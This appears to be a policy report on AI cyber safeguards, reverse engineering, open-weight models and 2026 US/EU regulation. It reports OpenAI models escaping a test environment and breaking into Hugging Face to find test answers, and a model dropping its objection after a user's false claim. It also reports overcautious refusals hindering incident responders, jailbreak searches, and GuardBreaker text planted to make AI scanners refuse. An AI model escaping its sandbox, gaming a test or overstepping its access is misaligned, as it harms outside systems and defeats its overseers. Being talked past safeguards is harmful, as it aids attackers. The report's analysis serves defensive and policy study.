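Other companies have found similar activity. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first time Google had found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI's help. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks its discovery may have prevented this. If so, threat researchers stopped the attack, rather than a model's safeguards.

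All these attackers got help from AI despite any safeguards in place, so misuse is real and safeguards often fail to stop it. But many of the safeguards were weak. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has no classifier that blocks cyber requests. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable and Mythos models, which have much stricter protection.

That is encouraging, but Fable 5 was publicly available for less than three of the nine months, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it notices. An attacker who started on Fable could also appear in the figures as an Opus user, because flagged requests to Fable go to Opus 4.8.

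### Why companies don't rely on stated intentions

Models are bad at detecting when a user is lying. Cisco Talos studied prompt logs left behind by attackers and found that guardrails gave little protection, because most attackers got the model to comply without sophisticated techniques. One attacker was building a system to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The model flagged the plan as "phishing-adjacent" until the attacker claimed that the recipients had once joined the attacker's website. It then dropped the objection and made up an explanation for evidence that contradicted the claim.

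Refusals can also come too late. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that most of both models' blocks came after the attacker had already broken in, when he or she asked how to make money from the stolen data.

This strengthens the case for a separate classifier that ignores what users claim, but only for output that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. A working exploit would be much more dangerous there than an explanation of a printer driver.

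### What the models can do with and without safeguards

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures a model's hacking ability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks the model can complete. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of the tasks that leading models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by a wide margin. A later Mythos model became the first to complete all of AISI's simulated attacks, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The simulated networks had no defenders, so a well-protected company would be a harder target.

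Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* reports that Mythos turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, while Anthropic's previous flagship model produced two. It also criticizes Anthropic for publishing successes without saying how often the model wrongly flagged sound code as vulnerable.

In July, OpenAI's models carried out a real attack on Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability with its usual safety classifiers switched off. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the models escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in the software Artifactory. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed, but enough succeeded to compromise Hugging Face's production systems.

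Anthropic reported at Fable 5's launch that the model made no progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks with its classifiers on. But nobody in that test tried to get around the classifiers, and Anthropic had set them to block requests outright. In ordinary use, the weaker Opus 4.8 would still help an attacker whose request was flagged, unless its own safeguards also blocked the request.

Tests that did try to defeat the classifiers had mixed results. Outside hackers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards for all types of request, and found none. AISI made progress towards one in a short test, and Amazon's researchers soon found the narrower technique that led to Fable's suspension. Anthropic says it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, and it aims to make them slow and expensive enough to catch before anyone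 uses them at scale.

### How much time a safeguard buys

A safeguard that attackers eventually get around can still be useful if defenders repair their software in the meantime. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use those months to look for flaws before anyone can download a similarly capable model.

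Defenders need the time because repairs are slow. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic and its partners found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access scheme for defenders. A serious flaw took about two weeks to fix on average, so even a four-month delay is more than eight times as long.

But some volunteers who maintain open-source software asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't write fixes fast enough. A fix also protects only the people who install it, and publishing one can show attackers where the flaw was. Mythos Preview built working Linux exploits from published fixes in under a day each. Nobody will write a fix for the abandoned router, so a delay helps its owner only if they replace it.

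The gap between open and closed models is also shrinking. AISI measured it at six to ten months for models released during most of 2025. By August 2026, GLM-5.3 had beaten Fable 5 on CyberGym, so there may be no gap left on some tasks, unless Fable's safeguards lowered its score. But AISI warns against using its measurement to predict how soon open-weight models will match the jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

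### Would attackers simply use open models?

Anyone who wants to avoid a closed model's safeguards can download an open-weight model, and safeguards barely affected AISI's tests of two such models. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused occasionally and inconsistently, mainly on reverse-engineering tasks. Open-weight models are also cheaper. AISI put the cost of a long simulated attack at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

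Even so, Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers in Cisco Talos's study mostly used closed models. This may be partly because Talos's logs came from computers running tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, so it was less likely to see an attacker who used only a local model. Talos did see one attacker give up on a censored model and finish the task with an uncensored one.

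The effort attackers put into gaining access to closed models is better evidence that they value those models. Anthropic describes a hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, and a criminal who tried and failed to reach an unreleased Claude model in more than a dozen ways. Stolen keys also save money and hide who is responsible, so the hacktivist may not have cared which model the keys gave access to. But the criminal probably wouldn't have tried so hard to reach an unreleased model if a free download were just as good.

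After the Hugging Face attack, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said that limiting American models on "tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" only makes the United States less competitive (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). His objection is reasonable for tasks that GLM does equally well, such as explaining a short function. But it fails for Anthropic's strictest safeguards, which the company designed for abilities that open-weight models don't yet have.

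### The "safety penalty"

Safeguards also slow down security teams. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, argues that each refusal sends an analyst back to working by hand, possibly in the middle of an attack, while the attacker loses nothing. Bianco, who works at Cisco Talos, accepts that this was once a fair trade-off because closed models were so much better. Now that open-weight models have nearly caught up in reasoning, Bianco thinks defenders get little in return for putting up with the restrictions.

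Bianco's main example is Hugging Face's investigation of an attack that ran from 9 to 13 July, more than a month before Bianco was writing in late August. Refusals led the team to switch to GLM-5.2 during the investigation. Antipov writes that the safeguards treated taking an exploit apart almost like using one.

Bianco says that changing models after the refusals delayed the response. Hugging Face doesn't mention a delay in its disclosure and emphasises how much time AI saved overall. The blocked requests must have taken some of the team's time, but the company doesn't say how much. It says that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

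Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that defenders can't have tools refusing to examine malicious code during an incident, or getting their accounts flagged. Delangue's business depends on open models, but the worry is reasonable because few teams could have followed the attack by hand. The agents took 7,677 actions on its busiest day, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

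Verified access covers incident response, but a company needs to get it before an attack, because Anthropic aims to decide within two days, which is nearly half the length of an attack like this one. In Antipov's summary, Bianco wants organisations to have the final say over what their AI may do. They could run a model on their own hardware, rent machines for a model they have chosen, or automatically send refused requests to a backup model. Companies in the same industry could also pay for a shared model, if they agreed beforehand who could use it during a large incident.

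Defenders can also switch to open-weight models, which somewhat weakens Bianco's argument. If those models are nearly as good as closed ones, safeguards on closed models prevent little harm, but they also hinder defenders less. Refusals would hinder defenders more if open-weight models were much worse, but they would also keep more capability from attackers. Switching is harder for defenders, though, because every hospital and small company would have to find its own hardware, staff and permission to run a backup model, while a criminal needs only one working setup.

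Identity checks shift the burden to people who can't pass them, including most hobbyists and many one-person firms, and they don't reliably keep criminals out. The attacker who wanted the unreleased Claude model also mass-produced verified accounts by automating the identity checks at exchanges and marketplaces. In a separate scheme, the attacker let victims complete a real check and then took over their verified sessions. These schemes got around checks at other kinds of companies, but they help explain why Anthropic and OpenAI also require measures such as hardware keys.

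### Refusals that help attackers

Some attackers have started trying to trigger safeguards on purpose. The security company ESET found that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had added text to a malicious script used against a target in Ukraine. The text was meant to make an AI scanner refuse to continue before it reached the harmful code. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker but doesn't report that it worked on any scanner.

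Stricter safeguards make this kind of trick easier, but a security team can defend against it by treating a refusal as a warning. ESET advises against letting any single model declare code safe, and recommends further checks when a model gives no answer. Under that rule, the added text draws attention to the file it was supposed to hide. However, this creates more work for people, and ESET points out that attackers may also try to exploit the delay while a person reviews a file.

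A refusal can also reveal information. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* proposes that defenders treat a triggered guardrail as a sign that something may be wrong in the code they are checking. Attackers could presumably do the same, although safeguards also block harmless code, and much more work is needed to turn a rough idea of where a flaw might be into an exploit. This complicates the demand for better explanations of blocks, because telling a developer exactly which function triggered the classifier would make a false positive easier to fix but would also show an attacker where to look.

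### Repair is different from exploit development

Whether a safeguard prevents enough harm to justify its cost depends heavily on what it blocks. Suppose it blocks 1,000 requests for exploits and 1,000 requests to explain a function, and each wrong block costs the user $50 in lost time. The figures below are invented, based on the assumptions that people who ask for exploits are more often attackers and that refusing an exploit is more likely to stop an attack than refusing an explanation.

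| | Exploits | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests | 100 | 10 |
| Share of those where the block prevents an attack | 20% | 5% |
| Attacks prevented | 20 | 0.5 |
| Cost of blocking legitimate requests | $45,000 | $49,500 |
| Average harm per attack needed to break even | $2,250 | $99,000 |

Some attacks do more than $99,000 of damage. One criminal in Anthropic's report wanted between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for the data from a single intrusion. So blocking explanations could be worthwhile if many of the attacks it prevented were that serious. On these assumptions, though, the average prevented attack would have to be 44 times as harmful to justify blocking explanations as to justify blocking exploits.

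A company can also stop an attack without blocking explanations of code. Someone who understands a function usually still has to write an exploit to break in, and a safeguard can block that step. The drone case is an exception because the attackers wanted the knowledge itself. Investigating suspicious accounts, as Anthropic did, suits such cases better than blocking explanations for everyone.

The case for blocking is weak when a repair or interoperability project doesn't need a security flaw. Getting an old printer to work with a new computer or putting a new home screen on a television gives an attacker almost nothing.

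The case for safeguards is stronger when the repair needs an exploit. If the router owner finds a way past the update check and publishes it, criminals may be able to use it on every router of that model, and the manufacturer won't fix it. Exploits for televisions can also cause harm. One person in Cisco Talos's logs appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs while developing a tool to knock other systems offline by flooding them with traffic.

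AI companies could reduce this risk by distinguishing between exploits that work over the internet and those that require someone to open the device or plug in a cable. The second kind is much less useful to someone who wants to take over thousands of routers, but it may be all the owner needs. Companies could make this distinction mostly from what the user asks the model to produce, so owners wouldn't have to prove anything about themselves. This wouldn't help owners of devices that can only be accessed through the network, as far as anyone knows.

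### What would settle the question

Seven quantities matter most, and researchers have measured only some of them.

| Quantity | What is known |
|---|---|
| How many attackers use AI, and how much harm they do | Case reports and some counts of banned accounts, but no total |
| How much safeguards reduce a determined attacker's success | Company tests and searches for jailbreaks, but little evidence from real attacks |
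| How many blocked attackers succeed with another tool | Isolated cases |
| How far open-weight models trail closed ones | Four to seven months on AISI's tests in mid-2026 |
| How long flaws stay open | About two weeks to write a fix for serious flaws found through Glasswing; longer until everyone installs it |
| How often safeguards wrongly block reverse engineering | No published figure |
| How much time a wrong block costs | No published figure |

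The number of blocked attackers who succeed with another tool may matter most, because blocking them doesn't prevent their attacks. In the exploit example, if the share of blocks that prevent an attack fell from 20% to 2%, the average prevented attack would have to be one that would have caused $22,500 in harm, instead of $2,250, for the safeguards to break even.

AI companies could estimate part of this number together. Anthropic already shares intelligence about banned attackers with industry partners, so the companies could count how many of those attackers turn up on another company's service and record what they manage to do there. This count would miss anyone who moves to a model on their own computer. Investigators would have to find those attackers from the traces they leave, as Cisco Talos did, and look for logs from local models as well as from Claude Code and Codex.

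## Could future rules restrict AI help with reverse engineering?

New rules could restrict AI help with reverse engineering, but probably not by banning it. The main proposals in Washington concern catastrophes, such as a billion-dollar cyberattack, and would affect reverse engineers mostly by giving AI companies reasons to block more security work. In June 2026, US export controls on two Anthropic models similarly led to a stricter classifier that also flags ordinary debugging. Copyright law in the US and the EU permits a good deal of reverse engineering, but it doesn't require AI companies to help with it.

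### What US law allows

Decompiling a program makes a copy of it, so reverse engineers in the US rely heavily on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The leading case is Sega v. Accolade (1992). Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console without buying a licence. It disassembled three Sega games to learn what a game needed to run on the console, listed those requirements in a manual, and wrote its own games from the manual. A federal appeals court ruled that disassembly is fair use when it is the only way to reach a program's unprotected ideas and functions and the person has a legitimate reason for wanting them.

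In 2000, the same court sided with Connectix in Sony v. Connectix. Connectix had repeatedly copied the PlayStation's built-in software while developing an emulator that let people play PlayStation games on a Mac. The emulator competed directly with Sony's console but contained none of Sony's code.

These rulings protect people who study code in order to write their own, as in most interoperability work. They offer less protection to faithful reconstructions. The function the DX-Ball project rebuilt compiles to the same bytes as the original, and a court could easily treat a whole game rebuilt that way as a copy.

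AI also makes the separation that Accolade's manual provided less clear. Careful companies have one team read the original code and another write the new program from a description. A coding agent that does both jobs in one session has already read the original code when it writes the new program. It is an open question whether a fresh session that sees only the description would count as a separate team.

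When a program is behind a digital lock, fair use is not the only legal question. Section 1201 of the copyright statute, which Congress added in 1998, makes it illegal to bypass a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as encryption on firmware. Permanent exceptions allow a lawful user to bypass a lock solely to find out what an independently written program needs in order to work with the locked one, and allow a security tester to bypass one with permission from the computer's owner.

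Every three years, the Librarian of Congress also grants temporary exemptions on the Copyright Office's advice. The current set, from October 2024, covers good-faith security research, the repair of consumer devices, and making televisions and routers run other lawfully obtained software.

The owner of the abandoned router therefore has a good case for bypassing its update check to install new software. But the temporary exemptions cover only the act of bypassing the lock, not distributing a tool for it, so publishing the exploit could violate section 1201. An AI company whose model writes such tools on request has less reason to worry, because the ban is aimed at products and services designed or marketed for bypassing locks, which a general-purpose model isn't. A cautious lawyer might still prefer the model to decline.

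Contracts can take away much of this freedom. Many software licences forbid reverse engineering, and US courts have enforced such terms. In Davidson v. Jung (2005), volunteers had reverse engineered the online service for Blizzard's games and built a free alternative. A federal appeals court held that they had given up any right to do this by accepting the licence. A manufacturer is unlikely to sue one person over a television, but a company that takes apart a competitor's product runs a real risk of being sued. Trade-secret law is more permissive, since the federal statute doesn't count reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a secret.

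### What EU law allows

The EU has specific rules for software instead of a general fair-use doctrine. Article 5 of its Software Directive lets a lawful user observe, study and test a program while running it, to work out the ideas behind it. Article 6 lets that user decompile the program when this is indispensable for making an independently created program work with it. The user may decompile only the parts needed for that purpose, and only if the necessary information isn't already readily available. A licence can't take away either right, which is the biggest difference from the US.

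Article 6 could cause trouble for people who use cloud models because it forbids passing on what they learn from decompiling unless interoperability requires it. Sending a thousand decompiled functions to an AI company arguably breaks this condition. Running a model on the user's own computer avoids this problem.

In Top System (2021), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a lawful purchaser may also decompile a program to correct errors that affect its operation, without meeting Article 6's conditions. The contract can regulate how the purchaser does this but can't rule it out. The case arose after a Belgian government recruitment office decompiled part of a program to switch off a faulty function, and the developer, Top System, objected.

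That helps someone whose television keeps crashing, but it may not help someone looking for security holes. The court had in mind defects that stop a program from working as intended, and a program with a security hole can work as intended until somebody exploits it.

### When the law and the provider disagree

Fair use and the EU exceptions are defences against a copyright owner's claims, but they don't require Anthropic or OpenAI to help with the work. The router owner can be within a section 1201 exemption and still have Opus 5.5 pass the request to an older model. Whether the work is legal depends on who owns the router and what the owner is trying to do, and a classifier doesn't have that information.

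Providers also restrict lawful work for reasons other than security. Anthropic gave copyright as its reason for the October rule against recreating specific games, but the rule's original wording prohibited more than copyright law does. Copyright doesn't protect the rules of a game, so someone may lawfully write a game that plays like an older one, provided that the code and artwork are new and the look isn't too close to the original.

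Cyber classifiers can also allow work that breaks the law or a contract, so getting help from a model is no evidence that a job is legal. Anthropic's list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should cover excludes game modding and cheating. Either can break a game's licence, and bypassing copy protection to do it may violate section 1201. Similarly, if a US maker of guitar pedals uses a model to work out a rival's algorithm, and the rival's licence forbids reverse engineering, that is a breach of contract. But nothing about the request looks like a cyberattack, so there is no reason for a cyber classifier to block it.

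### The export controls of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to let the government examine their strongest models before release. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

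The Commerce Department regularly uses private letters like this one to stop chip companies from supplying particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it shut out every foreign national in the world. The article also notes speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February.

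Mayer Brown, a law firm, raises a more basic objection, that the department may lack authority over remote access. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give it that authority, which suggests it didn't already have it. If the government's reading is right, answering a Canadian analyst's question about a binary could count as an export. The firm accepts that the government had some factual basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence would use the models, but this doesn't explain requiring a licence for every country.

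The government backed down in two steps. On 26 June, it let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. On 30 June, Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce.

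Meanwhile, Anthropic had worked closely with the government to train its new classifier. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong.

This episode should worry reverse engineers because it took so little to bring about a stricter classifier. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique exposed only routine defensive work, and the stricter classifier affected routine work too. No published rule required the change. Anthropic made it while two of its most important products were off the market, which left the company poorly placed to argue for fewer false positives.

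Anthropic has since proposed a 0-to-4 scale for how serious a jailbreak is, to give companies and governments an agreed basis for acting. The score depends on how much further the jailbreak takes an attacker than existing tools do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to discover. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors.

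Since weaker models could match what Fable 5 did, the Amazon finding would probably have scored 0 or close to it on the draft scale. The scale suits Anthropic, which drafted it with industry partners just after the suspension. Officials might reasonably worry about what else the same method could extract from a model as strong as Fable 5. The draft lets assessors raise a score that seems to understate the danger, but it doesn't let them lower scores.

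### Where new restrictions could come from

Any federal bill that Congress doesn't pass before its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

| Route | Status in December 2026 | Does it reach reverse engineering? |
|---|---|---|
| Government review before release | Operating under unpublished terms | Not by name, but it includes classified tests of cyber ability |
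| US role in Anthropic's highest access tier | Operating | Only when the work involves critical systems |
| FRONTIER Act | Not enacted; before House committees | Indirectly, through cyber weapons and cyberattacks |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not enacted; introduced in July | Only by shutting down a whole model |
| Senate draft on AI safety | Not enacted; in negotiation in September | Indirectly, through a duty of care |
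| Remote Access Security Act | Not enacted | Indirectly, through foreign users' access to cloud models |
| EU AI Act | In force | Indirectly, through duties to reduce cyber risks |
| Limits on open-weight models | No general US ban | Indirectly, by removing an alternative to closed models |
| Pressure from manufacturers | Little public evidence so far | Directly, if AI companies give in to it |
| Next section 1201 review | Current exemptions run to October 2027 | Directly, but it binds users, not AI companies |

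### Government review before release

The full text of the June executive order, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), never mentions reverse engineering. Under a voluntary scheme, developers may let the government examine a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and officials may help choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their cyber abilities. The order explicitly doesn't authorise any licensing requirement.

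Critics think the system has become mandatory in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned a broad launch, but two weeks after the order against Anthropic it limited the model to a small group at the government's request. It released the model broadly only after the administration approved the launch in July. The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank and a fierce critic of President Trump, but OpenAI itself announced the government's request. OpenAI had also just seen Anthropic lose its two newest models, which gave it a strong incentive to agree.

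CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finalised the detailed framework in August but didn't publish it. In October, outsiders still didn't know which models it covers, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in early November the White House refused to give key documents to Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them and reached an agreement with the government in September. The large AI companies have read the framework, but open-source developers were largely absent from the preview, as Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

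A 30-day delay wouldn't change what a model answers once it is on sale. The bigger risk is that the reviews will push companies towards blocking more, unless somebody also measures false positives. Anthropic has promised to let officials test its safeguards as well as its models before a major release. People who work in national security will naturally look for attacks that get through, and nobody in the process represents developers whose legitimate work, such as on a printer driver, triggers a classifier.

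The US government also helps decide who gets Specialized Access, Anthropic's least restricted tier, by reviewing applications with the company. That tier covers systems such as power grids, so the government's role doesn't affect hobbyists or most malware analysts. It would matter a lot if the government had the same role in the lower tiers, especially to applicants abroad, because the June order treated every foreign national as a risk.

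### Laws on frontier models

The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July. As of September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action since the bill was referred to committees that day. The bill addresses catastrophic risk from models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

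The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as help with a cyber weapon that isn't publicly available or a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Explaining a printer driver falls well outside this definition. Finding a new flaw in a router that millions of homes use might meet it, if criminals could do enough damage with the flaw. The definition excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion covers explanations of published flaws but not the discovery of new ones.

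The penalties would give companies a reason to be cautious. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the rules on transparency or independent assessment, but none for blocking legitimate work. However, the independent assessors would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that wanted a looser classifier could count malware analysis and repair among those benefits.

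The bill would also have made the June episode more orderly. The Commerce Department could restrict a model only if it identified an imminent catastrophic risk, and a trick that several weaker models could match would be poor evidence of one. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the company could challenge either. But this procedure would be mandatory only for restrictions based on catastrophic risk, so a future government might still try export controls on other national-security grounds.

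The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on the same day, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI Systems*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Reverse engineers would then lose access to the model along with all other users, as happened in June.

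A Senate draft might have more effect on everyday use. In September, negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty of care generally makes a company liable if it fails to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. If a criminal used a model to find a flaw in a binary, the victim's lawyers would ask why the classifier had let the request through. Someone who couldn't repair a television because the classifier blocked their request would have no comparable claim. How much this changed companies' behaviour would depend on the bill's wording, especially on whether following an industry standard counted as reasonable care.

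Both parties are interested in legislation. In September, Senators Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles that give the federal government a role in testing models, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Neither effort appears to be about reverse engineering, but federal tests could raise the same problem with false positives as the pre-release reviews.

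The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The voluntary code of practice that helps companies comply counts cyber offence among those risks, and mentions automated vulnerability discovery and exploit writing. Those activities are closer to a reverse engineer's work than anything in the FRONTIER Act's definition. The code still leaves the choice of safeguards largely to the developer, so a company can comply without refusing every request to search a binary for flaws.

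### Limits on open-weight models

Rules for open-weight models would matter because developers often turn to these models when other AI tools block them. The FRONTIER Act counts releasing a model's weights as a substantial modification, so the company releasing them would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks, but wouldn't need permission for the release. A kill-switch requirement could be much harder to meet, because the company can't shut down copies on other people's computers. If Congress applied that requirement to open-weight models, it could effectively ban the release of the strongest ones.

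American rules of this kind might have little effect on GLM, whose developer is in China. An import ban would be more direct. Senator Hawley proposed one for Chinese AI technology in January 2025, but Congress hasn't passed it. A ban could stop US hosting companies from offering GLM and discourage businesses from using it, but it couldn't remove copies people have already downloaded. Analysts at large companies would lose the most, because their lawyers would insist on compliance.

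### Manufacturers and copyright owners

Manufacturers can make reverse engineering harder without a new law by rewriting their licences, threatening toolmakers with legal action under section 1201, or asking AI companies to stop helping with it. Koebler suspects that AI companies are already protecting other large companies, but hasn't traced any block to a manufacturer's request.

Anthropic's game rule is the best evidence that worries about copying can change what a model will do. It took effect within weeks of the October boom in AI-made clones, and no legislature was involved. The makers of office and design software have far more money at stake than the publishers of old games. Microsoft, whose Office suite was among the cloned products, also sells access to Claude through its cloud service, so it can raise the issue as a business partner. There is no public sign that it has.

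A rule against recreating a specific commercial program would be a simple extension of the game rule. If Anthropic worded it as broadly as the first version of the game rule, it could also block people writing compatible programs, the kind of work Sega v. Accolade protects.

Copyright owners can also comment on the exemptions in the next section 1201 review. The Copyright Office invited petitions more than a year before each of its last two sets of exemptions took effect. On that timetable, the review for October 2027 would already be under way in December 2026. Manufacturers can cite the clones to argue for narrower exemptions, and repair groups can cite the revived exercise mirrors to argue for wider ones.

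Neither outcome would change what an AI company has to allow. In 2024, the Copyright Office rejected an exemption for researchers who test AI models for bias and other faults. It concluded that their difficulties came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms, not from section 1201. The Office would probably reach the same conclusion about someone who lost an OpenAI account for reverse engineering a television.

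### What could loosen access

One of Anthropic's rules should loosen as competitors improve. For Fable 5, Anthropic said it wanted to block "high-uplift vulnerability finding", meaning the discovery of flaws that other widely available models couldn't easily find. It is much less concerned about flaws that many models can find, because attackers gain little from one more tool that finds them. Each strong open-weight release should therefore shrink the set of requests that Anthropic means to block. But its separate restriction on searching binaries for flaws has outlasted several such releases, so stronger open-weight models don't automatically lead to looser rules.

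The drop in cyber blocks with Fable 5.2 suggests that better classifiers can reduce blocks without any change in the rules. Verification has also expanded during 2026, and organisations can now apply to Anthropic for AI help with exploit development and penetration testing. Individuals do not yet have an equivalent.

Right-to-repair laws put no duty on AI companies, but they make exploits less necessary, because an owner who can get a repair tool from the manufacturer doesn't need an AI model to find a way around a software lock. An EU directive that member states had to apply from 31 July 2026 stops manufacturers from using software or contract terms to obstruct the repair of certain products, unless they have a legitimate reason such as protecting intellectual property. The directive covers televisions and phones but not routers. Several US states require manufacturers to supply parts,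 tools and documentation.

Competition pushes in the same direction, because a developer whom Claude refuses can try Codex, Gemini or GLM. But competition protects developers less from the government than from a single company's caution. In June, one order against Anthropic was enough to make OpenAI limit its launch too. Chinese open-weight models were the main alternative outside the government's reach, so an import ban would hurt reverse engineers more than its text suggests.

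### Forecasts for 2027

The following are forecasts, and one serious attack could overturn most of them.

Congress is unlikely to pass a law in 2027 that explicitly restricts AI help with reverse engineering. A law resembling the FRONTIER Act is more likely. As written, that bill gives large developers at least a year to publish their safety frameworks, so even if it passed quickly, it would have little direct effect on ordinary users before 2028. Companies might tighten their classifiers earlier to prepare for it.

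Another sudden restriction like the one in June is more likely than a new statute. Because the government withdrew its order, the court may dismiss the lawsuit by Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, without deciding whether remote access to a model counts as an export. The Commerce Department could then try the same approach again. Any new restriction would probably affect the search for flaws in binaries first, and would block explanations of code mainly by mistake.

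The Copyright Office will probably recommend renewing the exemptions for security research, repair, televisions and routers, as it did in 2024. Using closed models to explain functions and rebuild interfaces should get easier during 2027, because classifiers are improving and free models already do this work. Individuals probably still won't be able to get a working exploit for their own router from the leading American models, even where the law would let them use it.

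This forecast would be too optimistic if investigators traced a major attack to a firmware flaw found by a public model. The government's framework, once published, could shift it either way, depending on whether it requires reviewers to count the legitimate requests that a safeguard blocks.
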